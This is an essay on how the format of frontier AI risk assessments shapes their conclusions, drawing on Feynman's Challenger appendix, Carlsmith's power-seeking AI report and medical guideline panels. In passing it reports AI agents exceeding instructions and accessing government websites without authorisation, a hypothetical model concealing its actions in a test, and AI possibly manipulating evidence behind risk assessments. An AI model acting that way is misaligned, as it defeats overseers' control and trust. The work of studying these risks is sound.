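# Single-author and committee risk assessments for frontier AI decisions

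## Who writes a risk assessment, and what a decision-maker needs from it

A frontier AI risk assessment is a written judgment of how likely an AI model is to cause serious harm and how severe that harm would be. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers write most of these assessments about their own models, and their executives and boards use them to decide what the company may do next. Regulators and governments need the same kind of judgment to decide whether a model is safe enough.

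A risk assessment can come from one named person, a panel whose members must agree on a text, or an organiser who uses a rule to combine experts' separate estimates. The format can change the conclusion even when the evidence and the experts are the same.

### The decisions at stake

Developers rely on risk assessments to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, whether staff may use it inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to pause training.

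A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, above its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the first time any of its models had been placed there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools and access, discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company holds back a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks of release. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

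Some thresholds leave much to judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The company also treats the threshold as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. At double the pace, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in effective scale would bring an 81-fold gain. No single test can settle whether the threshold has been met, and two careful people might read the same evidence differently.

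Developers decide on internal use before release, mostly out of public view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such decision. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

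In August 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller-scale work gave more evidence that the models behave as intended, according to the company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. That pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a review before a model moves from one to the next.

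Companies are beginning to formalise pauses of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring commitments to halt development when dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI as engineers can for aviation or nuclear power.

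### What the decision-maker needs

Decision-makers often don't assess the risks themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. That committee has sometimes needed more than a bare verdict. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review (quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, 2026).

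A useful assessment starts with an estimate that the decision-maker can compare with a rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards express risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates both for three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI systems. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

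The rule for how much risk to accept is often weaker than the risk estimate compared against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Neither a 2 percent nor an 8 percent chance of harm clearly breaches a limit defined only as "acceptable". Most of the companies also left unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse.

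Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. So a decision-maker who is given a score also needs to know how uncertain it is and whether the people who produced it agreed.

### Three steps and four formats

Producing a risk assessment involves three steps that an organisation can arrange separately, though the phrase "single author or committee" doesn't distinguish them. Somebody has to examine the evidence and judge the risk. If several people do this, somebody has to combine their judgments into one conclusion, by weighing them personally, by discussion or by arithmetic. Somebody also has to control the final wording that the decision-maker reads. The wording matters because "2 percent", "unlikely" and "low" can all report the same judgment, but only "2 percent" can be compared with a numerical limit.

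| Format | Who forms the judgments | How the judgments become one conclusion | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-author assessment | One named person, who may consult others | The author weighs everything | The author, who answers for it |
| Committee assessment | The members, usually in discussion | The members negotiate | All members, since each must accept the common text |
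| Chaired panel | The members and the chair | The chair weighs the members' advice | The chair |
| Structured elicitation | Experts, separately and under fixed rules | A stated method, such as taking the median | Whoever writes up the result |

In a single-author assessment, one person answers for the argument and the conclusion, though they may interview fifty colleagues and change the draft after each conversation. A chaired panel also ends with one person's text, but its members have a recognised role as advisers, so the chair cannot simply leave them out of the process. In a committee assessment, no member has the last word, and a member who refuses to accept a sentence can hold up the whole document.

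Structured elicitation protects the early steps best, because the experts give their estimates separately and the organiser sets the method for combining them. It protects the wording less, because someone still has to write the paragraph around the number and can call 8 percent "modest" or "alarming".

Real procedures mix the formats. Anthropic's, for instance, resembles a chaired panel with two chairs. Under its policy, staff experts draft the company's risk report, colleagues comment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

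### Dissent and dilution

People often conflate two common complaints about risk assessments written by groups. The first concerns dissent, a participant's judgment that differs from the reported conclusion. A group can publish dissent and the reasons for it as a minority statement, inside the report or alongside it, or leave it out. The second concerns dilution, where the published conclusion is weaker or vaguer than the evidence or the authors' own beliefs would support.

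A report can hide disagreement or be too vague, and it can have one fault without the other. A panel might write, "We put the chance of serious harm at 2 percent," although one member believes the figure is 30. That estimate is precise, but the decision-maker doesn't learn that a member disagrees. If the panel instead writes, "Some members consider the risk negligible and others consider it substantial, and further testing would be valuable," it discloses the disagreement, but the reader cannot tell whether "substantial" means 6 percent or 60.

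Hidden dissent and vague wording also need different remedies. A minority statement reveals hidden dissent but does not make a vague main text any clearer. Requiring a number fixes the vagueness, but it may lead a panel to settle on one figure and drop the member who will not accept it. General disclaimers help little with either problem. The paper by Ziosi and colleagues, for example, has 29 authors and a note that authorship does not necessarily mean endorsing every part of it. Readers learn from the note that there may be disagreement, but not who disagrees or about what.

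Dilution is also harder to detect, because a cautious sentence may accurately report poor evidence. To show that a panel diluted its conclusion, a reader has to know what the evidence supported or what the members privately thought, and the published text rarely contains either.

### Five assessors: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, five assessors study the same model, and each privately estimates the chance that it will cause serious harm. Their estimates are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent. The company's rule is to halt if the chance is above 5 percent.

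| Format | What the decision-maker reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single author, if it is one of the four lower assessors | 1, 2 or 5 percent | Continue |
| Single author, if it is the fifth assessor | 30 percent | Halt |
| Committee assessment | "The risk is low" | Probably continue |
| Chaired panel | The chair's figure, perhaps with a note about the 30 | Depends on the chair |
| Structured elicitation, using the median | 2 percent | Continue |
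| Structured elicitation, using the mean | 8 percent | Halt |

The median is the middle value when the estimates are put in order, here 2 percent. The mean is their sum divided by their number, here 40 divided by 5, or 8 percent. The median would still be 2 if the fifth assessor had answered 3 percent or 99 percent. The mean exceeds the company's 5 percent line whenever the fifth estimate is above 15, because the other four add up to 10 and a total of 25 gives a mean of 5. One alarmed assessor can therefore stop the model alone if the company uses the mean, but not if it uses the median.

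Four members of the committee can easily accept "the risk is low", and the fifth may give in because the sentence contains no figure to object to. The decision-maker then has a conclusion that cannot be compared with the rule, and no sign that anyone disagreed.

The right result depends on whether the fifth assessor knows something the others do not. Suppose this person ran a test that the others never saw, in which the model concealed its actions, and the others would move to 30 percent if they read the log. Then 30 percent is the best available estimate, and the median is too low by a factor of fifteen. The mean is also far too low, although it happens to fall on the correct side of the line. If the fifth assessor misread the log, the best estimate is about 2.5 percent, the average of the other four, and a company that uses the mean halts unnecessarily.

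A decision-maker who cannot tell which is true can still work out how likely the fifth assessor must be to be right for the rule to require a halt. If that probability is *p*, the overall chance of harm is 30*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) percent, which exceeds the rule's 5 percent limit when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Taking the plain mean of the five estimates amounts to setting *p* at 1/5.

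That seemingly low bar follows from the rule itself. A limit of 5 percent suits someone who regards the harm as twenty times as bad as a halt. If the fifth assessor is right that the risk is 30 percent, continuing is as bad in expectation as six halts (30 percent of twenty), which is five halts worse than stopping. If the fifth assessor is wrong, continuing is as bad in expectation as half a halt, so stopping is worse by only half a halt. Wrongly continuing is therefore ten times as bad as wrongly stopping.

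All of this is a substitute for asking the fifth assessor why. That conversation, or a second run of the test, might settle the matter, but a decision-maker who reads only "2 percent" or "the risk is low" does not know there is anything to ask.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

In many fields the decision-maker could look up the fifth assessor's record. If earlier warnings of 30 percent had come true about 30 percent of the time, the new one would deserve to be taken seriously. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. There is little data to check calibration against in frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that relevant historical data are missing for risks such as loss of control. They say expert elicitation may be necessary where data are sparse, but researchers have barely explored its proper use and limits for frontier AI. Older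 industries improved by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again.

The models also change quickly. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, and that same month was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Judging one model well is only partial evidence that an assessor will judge the next one well, and a committee that needs three months to agree on an assessment may finish after the company has moved on to a newer model.

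Much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a risk report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or because publication would help someone cause harm. Some of these reasons are good, but if the fifth assessor disagrees because of a confidential test, a public minority statement may have to omit the evidence that would persuade readers.

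Finally, the assessors usually work for the developer or depend on it for money and access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid a supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases might have been able to block publication of negative results. Five people who share an employer and read the same internal tests do not give five independent estimates, however carefully an organiser combines them. Anthropic's policy also raises the possibility that, for more advanced systems, AI models could produce much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. Assessors who relied on the same manipulated evidence could agree closely and all be wrong.

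## The case for one named author

A claim that an AI model is dangerous usually rests on a chain of smaller claims. An assessor might have to judge whether the model can plan a cyberattack, whether someone will use it for one, whether the safeguards will fail, and whether anyone will contain the damage in time. Supporters of single-author assessment argue that one person can hold the whole chain in mind, check that the steps fit together, and follow them to a definite conclusion.

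A group that votes on each step of an argument can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three panel members agree that a model is too dangerous to release if, and only if, it can plan an attack and its safeguards would fail. Ana believes both. Ben believes the model can plan an attack but trusts the safeguards. Chloe distrusts the safeguards but doubts that the model can plan an attack. Each step passes by two to one, so the panel has to call the model too dangerous, even though a direct vote on that conclusion would fail by two to one. Legal scholars and philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A lone author can also reason badly, but has no conflicting majorities to reconcile and no need to replace a number with vague wording to get everyone to agree.

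A named author is also accountable for errors. The risk to their reputation gives them a reason to take care, and a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to ask about it. When a committee gets something wrong, each member can say in private that the mistaken sentence was included to win someone else's agreement. Accountability can backfire, though, because an author who has defended a figure in public may be too proud to revise it.

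If the author sets out each step, critics can accept some steps and dispute others. One person can also work quickly, with no meetings to arrange or drafts to negotiate. These advantages don't make a lone author more likely to be right. Experiments on group judgment can test accuracy better than a few famous cases.

### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, which rubber O-rings should have sealed. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, led by former Secretary of State William Rogers. Its members included Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

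In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F of the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about how likely a shuttle was to fail on any given flight. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

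Feynman showed how he estimated the risk of booster failure. He started with figures from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

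For the shuttle's main engines he counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Since three had still occurred in the second half, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the known faults that nobody had yet fixed. Others had put the engine risk at:

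- 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent engineer consulting for NASA)
- 1 in 300 (engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center)
- 1 in 10,000 (engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines)
- 1 in 100,000 (NASA management)

Feynman's own estimate for the whole shuttle was a chance of failure "of the order of a percent".

NASA officials had defended their optimism by writing that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

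Feynman (1987) later described how he had drawn out the disagreement. At Marshall he asked three engineers and a manager to each write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman's appendix almost did not appear as he wrote it. He sent his findings to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who promised to show them to everybody. Feynman later learned that neither the commissioners nor the staff had seen them. By then the commission was spending its meetings on what members called "word-smithing", such as correcting punctuation and refining phrases, and Feynman could not get them to discuss ideas. When the commissioners did read his report, they all thought it belonged somewhere in the published volumes. The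 main text had a different style, so he agreed to an appendix. Keel then crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

After the commission's last meeting, Rogers proposed adding a recommendation that NASA continue to receive the support of the government and the nation. Feynman objected that this was outside their task and that they had never discussed it. Rogers replied that he had called the others and that Feynman had lost the vote. When Feynman called three of them, two did not seem to know what he was talking about.

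Feynman sent Rogers a telegram asking that his own signature be removed from the report unless the new recommendation was dropped and his appendix ran unaltered from a specified draft. They compromised by making the recommendation a concluding thought and changing "strongly recommends" to "urges", and Feynman signed. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he threatened to resign, but his own account mentions only the signature.

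The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011. Two ended in disaster, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a loss rate of about 1.5 percent. If management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been correct, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been roughly one in a million. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance would have been 39 percent.

Feynman already knew about Challenger when he wrote, so the 110 later flights, one of which was lost, are a fairer test of his estimate. The chance of losing at least one is 67 percent at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in 900 at management's figure. His estimate holds up well, even though NASA redesigned the faulty joint before flying again.

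Engineers already had the figure of 1 in 100, and Feynman got it into print. People also retell this story because he was right, and lone authors who were wrong seldom become famous for it. So the case is good evidence that a committee can keep an accurate number from its readers and that a determined individual can get it to them, but it is weak evidence of how often such a person's number is accurate.

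### Carlsmith's six premises

Feynman could count failed rockets, but Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was estimating the risk of something that had never happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it was that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which loosely meant an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His 2021 figures are now more useful as a worked example of the format than as a forecast.

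He concerned himself with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines, 65 percent. By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost.
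2. Incentives, 80 percent. There will be strong incentives to build them. The other 20 percent mostly covers worlds in which more specialised tools do the job well enough.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40 percent. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures, 65 percent. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expected warning signs first, but also expected some developers to ignore them.
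5. Disempowerment, 40 percent. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95 percent. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all six premises. He preferred numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they made it easier for people to disagree productively. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

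Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith published twelve sets of answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to publish. Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by twenty-one "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

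| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among ten reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

The range leaves out two of the twelve. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered a three-premise version and put the risk at 77 percent or more. An anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread a premise, had a total below 0.001 percent. One of the remaining ten gave no figure for the last premise.

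The highest of the twelve overall estimates is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is a little under 3 percent and the mean is about 17 percent, while Carlsmith's original estimate was 5 percent. Seven of the twelve are between 0.4 and 12 percent, so a few extreme estimates account for most of the spread.

The superforecasters' figures have a problem similar to the discursive dilemma. Multiplying their median estimates for the six premises gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median estimate for the whole argument. An organiser who combined their views premise by premise would therefore report a much smaller risk than one who combined their conclusions.

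### Objections to relying on one person

A single author's blind spots go straight into the text. Feynman examined the shuttle's boosters, engines and flight computers, and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter or the external tank. Columbia was lost because foam from the external tank struck the orbiter's wing. Feynman's estimate of the overall failure rate was about right, but someone using his appendix as a list of what to repair would have missed the cause of the next disaster. He also depended on colleagues for what he did see. General Donald Kutyna, a fellow commissioner, first asked him what cold does to rubber seals, and Feynman credited him for it.

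Carlsmith disclosed that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not fully correct.

An author also chooses which evidence to present, and doctors have long complained about this in medical reviews by single experts. In his introduction, Feynman contrasted worried engineers with complacent managers. But the Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of 1 in 10,000 was closer to management's figure than to the Marshall engineers'. To his credit he reported it, but in a parenthesis several pages later. Carlsmith's report omitted the evidence for one of his premises altogether. He explained that his 65 percent on timelines came from his own forecast, which drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion, but critics could not examine that evidence in the report.

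Readers may also mistake a precise figure for solid knowledge. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ran from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. A company with a 5 percent limit could get a "halt" from him one day and a "continue" the next. He disclosed all this in a footnote, but people who cite the report usually quote his 5 percent estimate.

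The last objection concerns pressure from an employer, which Feynman was unusually lucky to avoid. He wrote to his wife that he was the one commissioner with no organisation to fear. Kutyna could get into trouble with the Air Force, and the astronaut Sally Ride still had a job at NASA. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded efforts to reduce the risk he was estimating. His release note, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, described the views as personal and not the organisation's "institutional views". That told readers whom to hold responsible, but it could not remove whatever pressure he may have felt to take the risk seriously. An employee assessing an AI developer's own model would usually face pressure to play down the risk, with a release date and perhaps a salary at stake.

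### Do published reviews correct the author?

Defenders of single authorship reply that an author can invite critics and publish what they write. Some AI companies now seek outside reviews of their risk reports for similar reasons. The reviews Carlsmith received are a good test because readers can see the questions, the answers and many of his replies.

Reviews of Carlsmith's report showed clearly where reviewers disagreed with him. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's figures on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He lowered the probabilities for timelines to 25 percent, disempowerment to 20 percent and catastrophe to 50 percent, for a total of about 0.5 percent. With Carlsmith's timelines figure, his total would have been about 1.3 percent, so most of the gap between their totals came from the other two estimates.

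Aschenbrenner's main argument was that competition would keep misaligned systems in check, as it does for companies and countries. Carlsmith answered that humans could lose control without any single system taking over the world. No single human rules the chimpanzees, he wrote, yet they have lost control of their fate to humans as a group. Humans could lose out in the same way if none of the competing systems were on their side. That left the narrower question of whether people who could not build trustworthy APS systems would still have enough other advantages, such as control over computing hardware, to stay competitive. Carlsmith thought such advantages would be a temporary fix at best, while Aschenbrenner expected them to be ample.

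Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, disagreed in the other direction. He put the three premises of the shorter version at 85, 95 and 95 percent, against Carlsmith's 65, 35 and 20. Dividing his figures by Carlsmith's shows where they disagree. The ratio is only 1.3 for timelines, 2.7 for alignment difficulty and almost 5 for disempowerment.

That last factor reflected a dispute about how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. Soares thought an AI that could reason well enough to design nanomachines might gain a decisive advantage over humanity, while one that got 90 percent of the way there would have far less than 90 percent of the effect. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet and then improved gradually.

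Soares also criticized the format, arguing that a long chain of premises pushes the answer down. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, and six premises at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. Two other reviewers' experience supports him. Ben Garfinkel wrote in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he was surprised his answers came to 0.4 percent, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent.

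Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and argued that merging premises can hide how many things must go wrong. He also tried the three-premise version, which again gave about 5 percent. He admitted this was a weak check, since he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

The public exchange also exposed an error. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had read one of Kokotajlo's premises "wrongly, and too quickly", and promised to correct his reply. They still disagreed about the chance of APS systems by 2030, which Kokotajlo put at 50 percent and Carlsmith at 20, and they could not agree on whether the gap was large enough to affect decisions.

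Later researchers could also examine single steps. David Thorstad, whose review had given 0.1 percent on alignment difficulty and 0.5 percent on disempowerment, went on to study the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek power. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results offered in support of that idea. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that matches its claims with Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith later conceded that his report had paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face before trying to seize power, and said he had tried to do better in a subsequent report.

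The reviews have weaknesses as a substitute for a panel. The reviewers read Carlsmith's argument before giving their numbers, and it seems to have anchored some of them. Four gave exactly his 80 percent on incentives, and Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept" some of the figures. Carlsmith's employer also chose the reviewers, although their wide range of estimates suggests that it did not choose them for agreement.

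The reviews were also slow. Aschenbrenner's is dated August 2021, four months after the draft appeared, and the superforecasters' figures date from May 2023. If corrections take two years, an author's speed is less useful to a company deciding this month whether to release a model.

The reviews' effect on Carlsmith's conclusion is less clear. Ten of the twelve had appeared by May 2022. Seven of those ten put the risk below 5 percent and three put it above, yet Carlsmith's estimate went up. He may have found the minority's arguments better or learned something from AI progress in the meantime. The superforecasters' 1 percent estimate later moved him only somewhat. He said that their written arguments had not persuaded him, that he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

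Carlsmith gave no comparable explanation for the increase to more than 10 percent. He wrote that his probabilities had shifted but did not update the six original figures. Readers can therefore see that his total at least doubled, but not which premise changed or whether a reviewer prompted the change.

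## The case for a panel: how medical guidelines are made

Until the 1990s, doctors deciding how to treat a heart attack usually consulted a textbook chapter or a review article by an eminent specialist. Like Feynman and Carlsmith, the specialist decided which evidence to discuss and how much weight to give it. Doctors now rely more on clinical practice guidelines, which a panel writes after a systematic review, a search for every relevant study under rules fixed in advance. One reason for the change is that researchers compared the specialists' advice with the evidence available at the time and found the advice years out of date.

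### How far the experts lagged behind the trials

Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues published the best-known check of expert advice against trial evidence in 1992. They put the randomised trials of heart-attack treatments, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, in date order and pooled the results again after adding each one, a technique called cumulative meta-analysis. This gave them the earliest year in which the combined trials showed that a treatment saved lives. They compared that year with the advice in three decades of review articles and textbook chapters.

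Drummond Rennie, who handled the paper as an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and Iain Chalmers describe the results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. More than half the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific groups of patients, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked. Seven years after the trials had established a reduction in deaths of about 20 percent, 14 reviews still omitted the drugs or called them experimental. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the lag was 10 years, and a meta-analysis had been in print for the last six. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might shorten it.

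Antman's team had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody in the 1970s was pooling the trials each time a new one came out. Retesting the data after every trial also raises the chance of a false positive. But both kinds of drug became standard treatments for heart attacks, so the early signals were right.

However, the study compared informal reading with systematic pooling, not single authors with panels. One specialist with the pooled results could have recommended clot-dissolving drugs as early as any panel. The argument for a panel starts with the questions that pooling leaves open, such as whether a benefit is worth the side effects, whether results from middle-aged patients apply to an 80-year-old, and what to advise when nobody has run a good trial.

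### From question to vote

A modern panel first defines its question by specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter, because "does this drug work?" is too vague to guide a search. Specialists in research methods then usually carry out a systematic review and summarise the findings for the panel.

Panel members declare their interests before work starts. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) set eight standards for US guidelines, including one on conflicts of interest. No more than a minority of members should have conflicts, the chair should have none, and the guideline's funders should have no role in writing it. The standards cover "intellectual" as well as financial interests, so a researcher whose reputation depends on a theory should declare that connection.

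Next the panel rates the evidence. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system with four levels of quality: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without deciding who gets the treatment, starts at low. The panel can mark evidence down for five reasons:

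- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict
- patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too little data for a precise answer
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

The GRADE system can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) uses hormone replacement therapy to show what can go wrong when evidence isn't rated. Doctors had recommended it to protect older women's hearts because of observational studies, but randomised trials later found no such protection.

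The panel then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment, which GRADE rates separately from the quality of the evidence. A strong recommendation means the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and most patients should receive the treatment. A weak one means the benefits probably outweigh the harms, but the panel is not confident and many well-informed patients might refuse. The distinction matters because hospitals and insurers can use a strong recommendation to judge whether doctors are doing their job.

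Most evidence about catastrophic AI risk would rank as low or very low on this scale, since nobody can run randomised trials of a catastrophe. But later GRADE guidance allows a strong recommendation against a treatment when its benefits are modest and low-quality evidence suggests a possible catastrophic harm. A panel on AI could also separate the strength of its recommendation from the quality of its evidence, and advise a halt while acknowledging that it knows little.

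Discussion comes next, and it is the stage where a panel is most likely to go wrong. *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues, 2008) lists time pressure, fatigue and, above all, members with powerful personalities and intimidating reputations as problems. Some panels guard against these problems with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately over several rounds. Others use the nominal group technique, a structured meeting where every member gets an equal chance to speak and some time to form or rank opinions in private.

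Jaeschke and colleagues described the voting procedure of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, whose 2008 guidelines on severe infection involved more than 50 experts. Members voted anonymously on a form called the GRADE grid, choosing one of five positions on each proposal, from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it". Where disagreement persisted, the campaign made a recommendation only if at least 50 percent favoured it and fewer than 20 percent preferred the alternative. It called a recommendation strong only if at least 70 percent endorsed it as strong. Jaeschke and colleagues published the votes on four proposals.

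| Proposal | Strongly for | Weakly for | Neutral | Weakly against | Strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids when blood pressure responds poorly to first treatment | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steroids when blood pressure responds well | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Activated protein C for patients at high risk of death | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

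A subcommittee had proposed strongly recommending steroids for the first group of patients and strongly recommending against them for the second. Members of the full committee objected that they could not define a good response precisely enough to justify opposite instructions. Only 5 of 21 voters then chose "strongly for" in the first group and 4 of 21 "strongly against" in the second, so the campaign settled on weak recommendations. The votes show that most members were unsure themselves, though a reader who saw only the final text might take it for a compromise. Strictly applied, the campaign's rule should have blocked even the weak recommendation for the second group, because 5 of the 21 voters, or 24 percent, leaned towards giving steroids.

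A panel can be nearly unanimous and still be wrong. Twenty-one of 22 voters favoured activated protein C, an expensive drug for severe sepsis, but in 2011 a large trial found that it did not reduce deaths, and the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew it from sale. The voters had relied largely on the same earlier trial. The label on their recommendation was more accurate than the recommendation itself, since 15 members had said only "probably do it". Critics of the campaign's previous guidelines had also alleged that the drug industry was manipulating its academic authors. Private voting lets a junior member contradict a famous one, but Jaeschke and colleagues conceded that open voting might do more to restrain members with a conflict of interest.

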